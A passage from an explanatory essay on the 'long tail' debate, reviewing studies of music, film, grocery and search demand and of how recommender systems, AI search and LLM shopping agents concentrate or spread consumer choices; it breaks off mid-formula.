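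Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Elberse on the blog Marginal Revolution. He objected to her use of deciles and suggested that the best sellers and the long tail might both be growing at the expense of the middle, which he thought was compatible with Anderson's main idea. He also read her business advice as conceding that the theory is basically true, "just don't sell to the Long Tail alone." Elberse had agreed that online shops greatly widened access to obscure products, and had only warned companies against abandoning hits to pursue them.

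Elberse answered that Anderson was inconsistent about where the head ends, according to *Dialogue Regarding The Long Tail*. Tom Slee made a broader complaint in The Register's *The Long Fail* (2008), arguing that there were two versions of the long tail. In the inspirational version, mass markets dissolve into millions of niches. In the modest version, hits survive but matter somewhat less. Slee thought Anderson retreated to the modest version under criticism. Cowen was defending something close to that version, while Elberse was attacking the inspirational one, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

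The choice between absolute and relative measures explains why both sides could find support in the same Rhapsody data. But that choice can't settle the factual questions of whether most obscure titles sell at all, whether customers enjoy them, or how much revenue comes from titles a shop doesn't stock. A British study soon produced a much lower figure for that revenue than Anderson's.

### Tracks that nobody bought

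Will Page, the chief economist of a British royalty-collection society, worked with his colleague Gary Eggleton and Andrew Bud, who ran the technology company mBlox, to examine tens of millions of transactions from one large digital music seller. The Register's *Chopping the Long Tail down to size* reported that about 80% of the tracks had sold no copies. According to a later press report, *The Long and Short of It* (2008), more than 10 million of 13 million tracks went unsold in a year, and only 173,000 of 1.23 million albums sold any copies. About 52,000 tracks brought in 80% of the revenue.

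A conventional record shop stocked about 4,000 CDs, which also comes to about 52,000 songs. By Anderson's kind of measure, the head therefore took 80% of revenue and the tail 20%. The tail's true share was probably somewhat larger, because the shop's songs include thousands of album fillers and so are not the 52,000 best-selling tracks online. Even so, the result is a problem for Anderson in a way that Elberse's percentages are not, because it uses his kind of measure.

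The evidence is less solid than it looks. The three researchers presented their results at an industry conference and did not name the seller. American Songwriter's *85% of 2008's music went unsold* notes that Anderson was waiting for them to release more. The unsold tracks are also weak evidence of whether the tail was getting thicker, since adding millions of unwanted tracks takes no sales from the obscure tracks that do sell.

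Bud and Page's other finding was about the shape of the curve. They found that a log-normal curve fitted much better than a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the titles' sales form a bell curve, and sales drop ever more steeply toward the bottom of the list. If σ is the standard deviation of that bell curve, the least popular fraction *q* of titles takes this share of all sales:

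Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose that 1.5 million tracks sell at least one copy and that the top 5% of them take 80% of sales. Tracks that sell no copies are excluded. A power law with *b* = 1 and a log-normal curve with σ = 2.49 both fit these figures, but the power law gives the bottom half of the tracks 4.7% of sales and the log-normal curve gives them only 0.6%. Fitting a power law to popular titles and extending it to obscure ones will therefore overestimate the tail, as Liebowitz and Zentner later argued about books.

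Bud told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the log-normal shape might come from people talking to each other and following the media, whereas a power law would fit people choosing alone at their computers. Anderson had said nearly the reverse, attributing power laws to variety, inequality and word of mouth in a blog post that Slee reproduces in *The Long Tail 11.1*. If word of mouth can explain either curve, we can't infer from the curve how people chose.

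Page and Garland (2009), in *The long tail of P2P*, looked at illegal file-sharing, where music was free and no licence limited the supply. They found that 5% of the files accounted for 80% of the swaps, although they had expected a thick tail. On legal services, the top 5% of tracks that sold at all accounted for as much as 90% of sales. Removing the price and the licensing limits may have helped obscure music a little, but people still mostly wanted the hits. In nearly ten years of monitoring, Garland's company had never seen a big hit among pirates that was not also a top seller in shops. However, the study compares only percentages, and 5% of an enormous pirate catalogue could be many times a record shop's stock.

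### Netflix's growing catalogue

Tan and Netessine's Netflix data help separate changes in viewers' choices from growth in the catalogue. The number of films with at least one rating quadrupled between 2000 and 2005, which is why hits lost share by the absolute measure but gained share by the relative one.

The study's results for individual users depend on how popularity is measured. By rank number, a typical user's more obscure choices moved down the list by about 1.5% a month, while their more popular choices barely moved. When rank is measured as a percentage of all the films that users were rating, the obscure choices moved toward the hits by 1.2% a month and the popular ones by 2.6%. The two measures differ by 2.7 percentage points in each case because the number of films rated grew by 2.7% a month, faster than users' choices moved down the list.

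Lorin Hitt joined Tan and Netessine for the published version of the study. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Netessine blamed the difficulty of searching a huge catalogue, people's limited viewing time, and recommendation systems that suggested only what somebody else had already watched. He said a flood of bad niche films was not the cause.

The way films were counted weakens the claim that they arrived faster than viewers discovered them. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 films added to the count each year were new releases. Most of the others were older films that someone had rated for the first time. Each one entered near the bottom of the ranking, so the discovery of older films made demand look more concentrated by the relative measure. Many of these films would have been added even if tastes had not changed, because the number of people submitting ratings grew from about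 8,000 to 450,000.

Tan and Netessine also count 37,000 of Netflix's 55,000 titles as unrated in 2005. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's report that customers rented 95% of Netflix's DVDs every quarter. The public data may have left films out, or Netflix may have counted each disc of a television series as a separate title.

The same ratings do show a thicker tail by Anderson's definition. The published shares imply that films outside the top 3,000 received less than 3% of ratings in 2000 and between 10% and 14% in 2005. Much of that growth came from more such films being available, the effect Anderson attributed to unlimited shelves. The ratings do not support Cowen's guess that the middle was suffering most. The top ten films lost 45% of their share, films ranked 101 to 500 lost 29% of theirs, and films ranked below 500 rose from 29% of ratings to 52%.

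### What shops and producers could earn

By 2009 there was much stronger evidence for a business in stocking obscure music and film than for one in making them. A shop could benefit from titles that hardly sold if each cost almost nothing to keep. Elberse advised online retailers to widen their range if they wanted to keep heavy customers, who tended to choose more expensive subscriptions. Amazon could do this cheaply by charging outside sellers to list their own goods, and it bore costs only when a customer placed an order. But a wide range was not essential. Netessine pointed to Redbox, which won a large share of DVD rentals with kiosks that held about 400 discs.

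A producer owns only a few titles, so it can't add up small sales in the same way. Elberse reports that Americans bought 3.9 million different digital tracks in 2007. Of these, 91% sold fewer than 100 copies and 24% sold just one. Most cost 99 cents, so the typical track brought in less than $100 that year before the shop took its cut. Companies with old hits were better placed, because they had already paid to make those hits and could use new releases to revive interest in them.

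Elberse's case for continuing to bet on hits rests partly on the book publisher Grand Central. Its 61 new hardcovers of 2006 earned an average gross profit of just under $100,000. The most heavily marketed title cost $7 million and earned a gross profit of nearly $5 million, about four-fifths of the total for the list. The other 60 averaged about $20,000 each. But a publisher spends the most on books it already expects to sell, and one success doesn't show how often such bets fail. If the $7 million book had failed, the loss could have canceled out the profit from the other 60.

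These results are discouraging for producers with professional costs. A record label that spends $20,000 on an album needs thousands of buyers, and most albums gained few buyers through the new channels. Someone who records a song at home over a weekend, however, may be happy with 50 sales.

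## Web search and the question of who wants niche items

A sales curve shows how many copies each item sells, but not who buys them. Suppose a shop stocks only the most popular films, which account for 87% of demand. The other 13% could come from a few enthusiasts who watch almost nothing else, or from nearly everyone choosing an obscure film about one time in eight. The sales curve would be the same, but the shop would keep most customers completely happy in the first case and occasionally disappoint almost all of them in the second.

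In *Anatomy of the Long Tail* (2010), Goel, Broder and colleagues, then researchers at Yahoo, used five datasets to find out which account was closer to the truth:

| Dataset | Period | Users | Distinct items | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix film ratings | 1999–2005 | 430,000 | 17,770 films | 100 million |
| Yahoo Music ratings | 2002–2006 | 2.2 million | 703,000 songs | 755 million |
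| Yahoo search queries | September 2008 | 58 million | 512 million queries | 2.6 billion |
| Clicks on Yahoo search results | September 2008 | 58 million | 20 million sites | 2.5 billion |
| Web browsing, recorded by Nielsen | March 2009 | 109,000 | 2 million sites | 287 million |

All five had a large head and a substantial tail. For example, ten websites received over 15% of page views, yet more than 20% went to sites outside the top 10,000.

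### How many people a shop's stock would satisfy

The researchers imagined a shop that stocks only the most popular items. They called a user *p*-percent satisfied if at least *p* percent of the items that user rated, clicked on or viewed were in stock. They set the stock at 3,000 films, about what a large video shop carried, and 50,000 songs, about what a Wal-Mart carried.

| Stock | Demand covered | Users 100% satisfied | Users at least 90% satisfied |
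|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3,000 films | 87% | 11% | 63% |
| Top 50,000 songs | 66% | 5% | 32% |

Hardly anyone chose only the most popular items, which rules out the idea that most people want only hits. But 100% satisfaction is a very strict test, because the average Netflix user in the data had rated about 230 films and a single one outside the top 3,000 was enough to fail. The 90% test is more informative. Most film users would have found at least nine in ten of their films in the shop, but only a third of music users would have found that share of their songs.

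Small additions to the stock satisfied many more users. Going from 3,000 films to 3,500 raised the share of demand covered from 87% to 89%, but raised the share of users who were at least 90% satisfied from 63% to 70%. For web search, covering 96% of queries instead of 95% raised that share of users from 80% to 86%. (B. N. Kausik later applied these curves to labour in a model of automation.) Goel (2009), in a blog post also called *Anatomy of the Long Tail*, argued that shops deciding whether to stock an obscure title should ask how many customers it will gain them, not how many copies it will sell.

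The data don't fully support that lesson. A user counts as newly satisfied even if the shop goes only from stocking 89% of the titles they want to stocking 91%. The extra titles win a customer only if people abandon a shop that lacks a tenth of what they want. Some would have rented something else instead, and none of the five datasets records anyone leaving a shop.

The search figures have a further weakness, because a rare query doesn't always reflect a rare interest. Two people who want the same passport form may word their searches differently, and the researchers merged only simple variations. The data on clicks and browsing avoid this problem by counting websites instead of phrases.

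### What random choice would predict

The researchers tested whether everyone has the same mild taste for niche items. They used a null model, a simulation in which no user particularly favors popular or obscure items. Each simulated user draws a number of items to consume from the real distribution, so the mix of light and heavy users matches real life. The user then picks that many different items at random, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its popularity.

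If tastes worked this way, only 14% of users would be at least 90% satisfied with a shop that stocked 3,000 films. In the data, 63% were. For music, the model predicted that almost nobody would be that satisfied, but 32% were.

The gap arises because random choice would give users similar numbers of obscure films. A user who picks 200 films at random will get about 26 from the 13% of demand outside the top 3,000, and only about one such user in eight will get 20 or fewer. In the real data, many more users picked that few, so others must have picked well over 20 to produce the same total. Both accounts are therefore partly right, since nearly everyone occasionally wants something obscure, but some people want it much more than others.

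The researchers also measured each user's "eccentricity", the median popularity rank of the items they chose. The middle half of Netflix users had medians between 226 and 683. Even users at the upper end of this range made at least half their choices from the 683 most popular films, so niche films were a modest addition to their mainstream choices.

Heavy users were more eccentric on average. People who had rated about 3,000 songs had an average eccentricity of 35,310, compared with 16,821 for those who had rated about 500. But the number of items a person rated was only weakly correlated with eccentricity (0.2 for films and 0.1 for songs). Tan and Netessine concluded from the same Netflix ratings that niche films were watched mostly by a small group of heavy users. Heavy users did choose niche films more often, but 89% of users had rated at least one film outside the top 3,000.

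### Whether people like what they find

Some of these choices may have been disappointments. The Netflix ratings fit McPhee's double jeopardy, since average ratings rose with a film's popularity. In the music ratings, however, songs of middling popularity scored worst, and the most obscure songs scored slightly higher than the most popular ones. One possible reason is that people seldom come across an obscure song by accident, so most people who rate it may already be fans.

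Many people value items in the tail, even though those items have low average ratings. When Goel and colleagues counted only items that a user had given at least four stars out of five, 85% of Netflix users and 91% of Yahoo Music users had at least one favourite outside the shop's stock. For 32% of Netflix users and 56% of Yahoo Music users, items the shop didn't stock made up at least a tenth of everything they rated highly.

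Still, ratings and clicks are free, so people can rate or click on things they would not buy. Netflix also encouraged customers to rate films they had seen elsewhere so that it could improve its recommendations. Tan and Netessine found that in 1% of monthly records, a user had rated at least 227 films, more than anyone could have rented from Netflix in a month. Their results barely changed when they dropped records with more than 30 ratings, but a rating may still be for a film that someone saw on television and would never have paid to rent.

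The Netflix data also have a selection problem, since people who were unhappy with their local video shop had more reason to join. Goel and colleagues replied that they had found similar patterns in web search and browsing, where this problem matters much less. Those patterns support the general claim about eccentric tastes, but not the estimate that a video shop would fully satisfy only 11% of people.

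Grocery data provide better evidence on purchases. In *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, Neiman and Vavra (2019) used records from about 170,000 American households between 2004 and 2016. Within categories such as coffee, the typical household increasingly concentrated its spending on a few favourite products. Total spending across households became less concentrated because their favourites increasingly differed. For example, suppose four households each split their coffee money between the same two brands, and then each switches to a different new one. The number of brands each household buys falls from two to one, while the number bought by the group rises from two to four.

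The trend appeared within groups of similar age, income, race and education, so a widening gap between such groups doesn't explain it. It depended heavily on new products. When the economists looked only at products that a household bought two years running, total spending became more concentrated. Yeo (2022) directly compared the grocery baskets of pairs of households and found that they grew less alike between 2005 and 2019. Both results fit better with many households having niche tastes than with only a small minority having them, although they measure how much households differ, not how obscure their favourites are.

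### How a small lead in the tail can win most customers

If most people occasionally want something obscure, a shop with a slightly wider range of niche items may also gain their purchases of hits. Goel and colleagues modeled this with two shops, A and B. A customer first tries the shop where they last bought something. If it doesn't have the item they want, they try the other, and if they find it there, they start at that shop next time.

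Let *q* be the share of demand for items that only A stocks, and *p* the share for items that only B stocks. Each time a customer of A wants something, there is a probability *p* that they will have to go to B and will then stay there. Customers of B move to A with probability *q*. In the long run the two flows balance, and A's share of all completed sales is

*q* / (*p* + *q*)

The items that both shops stock drop out of the formula, however popular they are. Here is an invented example:

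| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for items that both stock | 85% | 85% |
| Demand for items that only this shop stocks | 4% | 1% |
| Share of sales if customers try a shop at random each time | 52% | 48% |
| Share of sales if customers return to the last shop | 80% | 20% |

A covers only three percentage points more of demand than B but makes four times as many sales. If B had no exclusive items, A would eventually take every customer. A longer tail of products could therefore coincide with fewer platforms.

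The model also suggests why a shop might list a competitor's goods, as Amazon does. Suppose shops A and B split the market evenly, and each has exclusive items worth 1% of demand. A then lists a third seller's items, worth another 3% of demand, and takes no commission. More customers start at A, and sales from A's own stock rise from 43.5% to 69% of all demand.

These results hold in the long run, which can be very long. If A's only advantage is exclusive items worth 1% of demand, a customer of B will make about 100 purchases on average before needing to switch. Someone who buys ten books a year would take about a decade, which gives B plenty of time to widen its range or cut its prices. The model leaves out prices. It also gives every customer the same tastes, which the researchers' own test had rejected. This matters because a customer who wants only items that both shops stock never has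 a reason to switch.

### Rare queries and the dominance of Google

Web search is a way to test whether coverage of the tail decides which platform wins. Search engines learn which results are useful from past users' clicks, so they have little to learn from when a query is rare. In 2020, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which they reported in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied the share of its click data used to produce results. Human assessors scored the results without knowing which search engine they came from.

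Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good with a fifth of its data as with all of it, while its results for rare queries kept improving up to the full amount. It roughly matched Google on popular queries but fell well behind on rare ones, which made up 74% of searches in the sample. That percentage depends on the sample size, since a query that Cliqz recorded once in a week could be common on Google. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

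More click data might not do much to help a smaller search engine compete. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, report that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing over a year were for queries that users entered fewer than 100 times. Yet they estimate that giving Bing all of Google's click data would raise the share of searches in which users click only the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and would barely change either company's market share. They regard this estimate as more speculative than their other findings, which come from an experiment with 2,354 desktop users.

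In that experiment, 58% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks. A third of those who switched kept Bing when they could choose again, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. The economists also reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some users. This lowered Bing's share by about 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

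Search users are therefore as loyal as the customers in the two-shop model, but for different reasons. In the model, people try the other shop whenever the first lacks what they want, so they soon learn what the other stocks. Many Google users had too little experience of Bing to judge it, and the economists estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they use. The Cliqz results are compatible with this, because Bing was much closer to Google on rare queries than Cliqz was. Poor coverage of the tail may keep a small newcomer out of the market without explaining why Google is so far ahead of Bing.

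## Search tools, recommendation systems and AI shopping assistants

When a shop moves online, its customers usually get more products and better tools for finding them at the same time, so either could cause a thicker tail. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011) separated the two in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* by studying a women's clothing retailer that sold the same products at the same prices through a printed catalogue and a website. Because both channels had the same number of products, absolute and relative measures of the tail lead to the same conclusion.

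Catalogue sales followed the 80/20 rule, with 20% of products bringing in about 80% of sales. Online, about 28% of products brought in 72% of sales, even though the shop had not added any products. A smooth curve through that point would give the top 20% about two-thirds of online sales, a sizeable drop from their catalogue share.

The gap in niche purchases between website and catalogue customers may partly reflect who shops online. It remained after the economists controlled for differences between the two groups, but they could control only for what was in the retailer's records. The same person might also browse the catalogue for ideas and use the website when already looking for something unusual. Customers who used the site's search and recommendation tools bought more niche products, and the economists concluded that easier searching explained part of the gap. That is plausible, though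 people who want unusual products also have more reason to search.

### Wider choices for each person, narrower choices for everyone

A search box responds to what a shopper types, while a recommendation system often relies on what other shoppers bought. Because of this difference, recommendations can narrow the long tail where search would widen it. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) shows, using a mathematical model and simulations, that recommendations can make each person's purchases more varied while making total sales more concentrated.

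In an invented example, four readers each have a favourite crime writer (A, B, C or D) and buy two books a month by that writer.

1. One month, the first reader happens to try a book by a fifth writer, H, instead of a second book by A.
2. The system looks for writers that crime readers bought besides their favourites. H is the only one, so it recommends H to the second reader, who buys a copy.
3. Half the readers have now bought H, which makes H a stronger recommendation for the other two. They each buy a copy as well.

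| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writers each reader buys | 1 | 2 |
| Share of purchases that any two readers have in common | None | Half |
| Top writer's share of sales | 25% | 50% |
| Combined share of A, B, C and D | 100% | 50% |

Every reader could truthfully say that the system had broadened their reading. H may be no better than the other authors, and if the first reader had picked up a book by J instead, they would all be reading J.

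*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* treats the effect on sales as dependent on the type of recommender, which a shop can choose. If the system had recommended B to A's reader, C to B's, D to C's and A to D's, each reader would still have two writers, but no writer's share would have risen above 25%.

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested the theory with a randomized experiment on a large North American retailer's website. Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour led people to products that were new to them, but sent similar people to the same ones. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products' share of sales fell.

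An experiment on Spotify produced nearly the opposite pattern. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared users who were recommended podcasts based on their music listening with users who were shown podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalization raised podcast streams by 29%. It made each user's podcast listening about 12% less varied, but podcast listening across all users about 6% more varied.

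The two experiments are easier to reconcile given that the retailer's control group had no recommendations, while Spotify's had something close to a bestseller list. Personalized recommendations can spread demand more widely than a bestseller list does and still concentrate it more than people would by themselves. Another Spotify study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, found that listening driven by algorithms was less varied than listening that users chose for themselves. Users who came to listen more widely over time did so mainly by relying less on recommendations.

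Even a simple popularity ranking has mixed effects. In a restaurant experiment reported in *Observational Learning*, telling diners which five dishes were most popular raised demand for those dishes by about 13% to 18%. Naming some sample dishes had no significant effect, so the diners were responding to other people's choices, not just to the mention.

Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, pointed out that the same level of popularity is a stronger sign of quality for a product with narrow appeal. If a photographer and a bagpiper each have 200 clicks on a wedding website, the clicks suggest that the bagpiper is unusually good, because nearly every couple wants a photographer and very few want a bagpiper. Their experiment on a real wedding services site supported this idea. Vendors with narrow appeal benefited more from having their popularity shown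 than equally popular vendors with broad appeal.

A bagpiper with as many clicks as a photographer is not in the tail, so this doesn't mean that popularity information shifts demand toward the tail. Tucker and Zhang's *Long Tail or Steep Tail?*, an earlier version of the work, raised the competing possibility that customers would flock to whatever was already popular. Both can happen on the same site, and those who gain can include a few specialists who already had an audience.

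### Asking a language model for a brand

Language models could improve on all of these tools. Shoppers can describe in ordinary words what they need a product to do instead of guessing at keywords, and an assistant could read every listing and review to find the one obscure product that fits. But a popular model may give millions of shoppers much the same answer, whereas human sales assistants differ in their opinions. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) adds that models tend to reproduce average preferences from their training data, and that the leading models are trained on overlapping text.

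Some of the best evidence for the worry that AI assistants recommend only a few brands comes from cordless drills. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five product categories, repeating each request 40 times per model. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists of drills. Because each list was limited to five brands, no other brand appeared.

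The models' picks were concentrated on a few brands, but not always the most popular ones. The models never named Craftsman or Black+Decker for drills, although both are large brands. For cruises, they often recommended Viking but almost never Disney, which consumers think of much more readily. A brand's Google search volume predicted its prominence in the lists better than its advertising spending did. For drills and hiking jackets, the models leaned toward premium brands.

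Telling the models what the shopper needed changed the lists, though unevenly. One request came from a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable waterproof jacket for school field trips. Across 20 such descriptions of jacket buyers, L.L.Bean went from none of the lists to 5%, while Craftsman went from none to 35% with descriptions of people who needed drills. Adding language from the brands' own marketing raised L.L.Bean to 89% of lists and Craftsman to 81%. The models could therefore name these brands but often didn't when given an ordinary description of a need, which is a problem for shoppers who use an assistant because they don't know what to ask for.

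L.L.Bean is hardly a niche company, so the experiment leaves out most of the tail. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested unknown brands by inventing them. It gave three models sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine fictional ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, though a random choice would have picked it about 67 times. A careful human might also choose the familiar name when everything else is equal, since a known company has a reputation to lose. The result shows how models choose between otherwise identical products, but it does not show that they would reject a better product from an unknown maker.

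A shopper who asks several AI models may get a longer list of brands but still miss the obscure ones. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that different companies' models tended to miss the same long-tail brands, even though they disagreed about which other brands to recommend. Anthropic's models relied more on what they had learned in training, while OpenAI's relied more on pages they retrieved.

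The evidence is more mixed on how large language models compare with older recommendation systems. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that off-the-shelf models often favour popular items less than traditional systems do. They can also recommend new products with no sales history, because they can use product descriptions. But *LBR* (2026) cites work suggesting that models may favour popular items more strongly after further training on recommendation data, which a retailer would probably do.

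In one test in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), less popular items made up 40% of the models' wrong predictions but only 15% of their correct ones. The gap was much smaller in another test, where they made up 45% of wrong predictions and 39% of correct ones. If obscure recommendations are more often wrong, a company that rewards its system for accuracy will push it back toward popular items.

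### Search engines that write the answer

AI search seems to favour the tail more than ordinary web search does, at least in the websites it cites. More than 97% of clicks in ordinary web search go to the first page of results, so a page ranked fiftieth gets almost none. AI search can draw on pages ranked much lower. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. On average, 27% of the domains cited in an Overview were not among Google's top 100 results for the same query.

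Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared three Google systems on 11,500 queries and checked how many of their sources came from the 1,000 most popular websites:

| Share of sources from the top 1,000 websites | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-ranked source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

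The difference is largest for the first source, which people are most likely to see. Part of the shift comes from publishers blocking the crawler that gives Gemini access to their sites. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers for this reason, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and *Nature*. But even allowing for blocking, both AI systems cited popular sites less often than ordinary search did. The clearest exception was Google's own YouTube, which both systems cited more often.

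Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems examined in *Answer Bubbles* (2026), but it also appeared less often in AI answers than in ordinary search results. It was cited in 81% of Google's ordinary results, 49% of answers from OpenAI's search model and 28% of AI Overviews.

Whether AI search tools cite less popular sites than ordinary Google search depends on the system. Kirsten and colleagues ranked the cited sites by popularity, counting only those among the million most visited. The median site ranked 2,352nd in ordinary Google results, 5,647th for Perplexity's Sonar, and 1,124th for a version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search. That version often cited nothing. When the researchers repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% for ordinary results, so a small website cited in an AI answer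 may not stay there long.

AI search tools can cite many obscure sites and still give a large share of their citations to a few domains. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, while 83% of the domains it cited received no more than two each. Microsoft's Copilot was much less concentrated, with 16% going to its top 25. For niche products, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search engines relied on a concentrated set of shared sources. A small manufacturer's visibility could therefore depend on whether a few review sites had covered it.

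Some of the obscure sources are not specialists. *Synthetic Sources?* lists several little-known sites where every page checked was probably written by AI, including one with 62 cited pages. Drawing on a wider range of sources also did not make the AI systems' answers broader. Kirsten and colleagues extracted the main concepts from all the engines' responses to each query. Ordinary Google results covered 78% of these concepts on average, while the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%.

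A citation is also worth less to a website than a place in the old search results if the reader gets the answer without clicking. Grossman and colleagues expect AI search to benefit niche publishers at the expense of established ones. Their citation data support this, but niche publishers could receive a larger share of citations and still get fewer visitors.

### Agents that choose and buy

Unlike a search engine, a shopping agent chooses which product to buy. In Allouah, Besbes and colleagues' *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), three models shopped in a mock online store that displayed eight real Amazon listings at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories a few products accounted for most purchases, and the agents never bought certain brands of stapler.

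The researchers then randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, badges and positions on the page. They fitted a standard model of choice in which each product has a score, *U*, and the probability that the agent buys product *j* is

exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

The score includes the number of reviews as β × ln(reviews), so doubling a product's reviews multiplies its odds of being chosen over any other product by 2^β. The estimates of β were 0.415 for Claude, 0.501 for Gemini and 0.739 for GPT-4.1, so doubling the reviews raised the odds by 33%, 42% and 67% respectively. This affects the long tail because bestsellers collect the most reviews. An agent that favors products with more reviews sends more buyers to products that already had many, much as the recommendation system did for writer H.

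A product's position on the page, which has little to do with its quality or popularity, also affected the models' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row could raise Claude's selection rate about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, market shares shifted substantially and the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A seller could lose much of its business after such an update without changing anything itself.

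Small sellers might be able to exploit these tendencies. When the researchers had another model rewrite one product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone case gained 24 points. Although nobody tested it, the advantage would probably shrink if every seller did this at once.

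These experiments don't support the idea that AI assistants patiently compare every product. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a stronger case from a simulation called Magentic Marketplace, where agents favoured the first offer they received so heavily that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality. But the mock store's instructions encouraged a mainstream choice by telling the agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and that it should decide what would suit a typical person. The agent also had only eight products to choose from, which is a very short tail.

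In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether an agent can match individual tastes. They asked 348 people to choose at least ten films, books and podcasts from lists of 150 each that mixed well-known and obscure titles. GPT-5 mini then chose from the same lists for each person, first with no information about them and then with a short profile based on their past conversations with ChatGPT.

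Without the profile, the agent chose much more popular items than people did, by about 2.2 standard deviations. With the profile, it chose less popular items than people did, by about 0.7. So the same model can push demand toward the head or the tail depending on the information it is given. The personalized choices were spread across categories about as evenly as people's own choices, but the items were more alike, as measured by their embeddings (numerical representations of each item). That resembles the Spotify result, in which personalization made people differ more from each other while each person's listening became less varied.

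An AI agent can choose obscure items without choosing them for the people who want them. Goel and colleagues found that some people want niche items much more than others do. Most of the personalized agents that Matz and colleagues tested did not reproduce this difference, so people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than anyone else to get unusual selections. The selections matched people's appetite for niche items much better when the agent was given their actual choices in the same category, particularly if it picked all the items at once. But this information also made the selections more popular and less varied.

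The team's other experiment was less favorable to the tail. GPT-4o chose one page from each of many pairs that 1,000 Facebook users already followed, and its choices were more popular than random picks from the same pairs, with or without a user profile. The profile cut the difference in popularity by more than half, from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.08. An agent that is almost neutral on average could still spread demand more widely than a bestseller list if it replaced one.

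### From mock shops to real markets

The effect on sales depends on how many people follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23% of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. If 23% of drill buyers chose only from the five brands in Malthouse's lists and everyone else shopped as before, a brand outside the lists would lose 23% of its sales. The loss would be smaller if people used AI mostly to compare products they already had in mind. Malthouse and colleagues had also switched off web search, which many shoppers would use.

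Real markets also react to the choices AI agents make. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers. Their first choices were extremely concentrated, but prices, capacity and ratings then changed in response, and whether the concentration lasted depended on the market's rules. When a popular carrier runs out of trucks, other carriers can get some business and a chance to earn ratings. This limit on concentration would be weaker for digital goods, where much of the long-tail debate began, because a product such as a song can't run out.

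Whether a single AI adviser narrows the long tail also depends on what shoppers would use without it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. In shopping, the alternative to a model is often a bestseller list or a shelf that holds five brands of drill. If those already lead everyone to DeWalt, a model that also recommends DeWalt takes few sales from niche brands.

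Randomized trials on live platforms could settle much of this, but only if they record which products sell. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports several trials on a retail platform with hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small. Most of the AI features raised sales, some by 2% to 3%. But the main outcome was total spending, which could rise because shoppers found obscure sellers or because more shoppers bought bestsellers.

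## Recorded music, from cheap recording to AI-generated songs

Most tracks in a large digital catalogue sell little or nothing. But if record labels can't predict which songs will succeed, releasing more of them produces some unexpected hits along with the obscure ones.

### Why more songs can mean more hits

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated the welfare benefits of songs that nobody would have released at the old costs. The shelf-space argument, by contrast, is about how many existing songs a shop can stock. The number of new music products released each year tripled between 2000 and 2008 because recording, promotion and distribution had become much cheaper, even though worldwide revenue from recorded music collapsed.

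In their model, a label forecasts a song's revenue as

*y*′ = *y* + *v*

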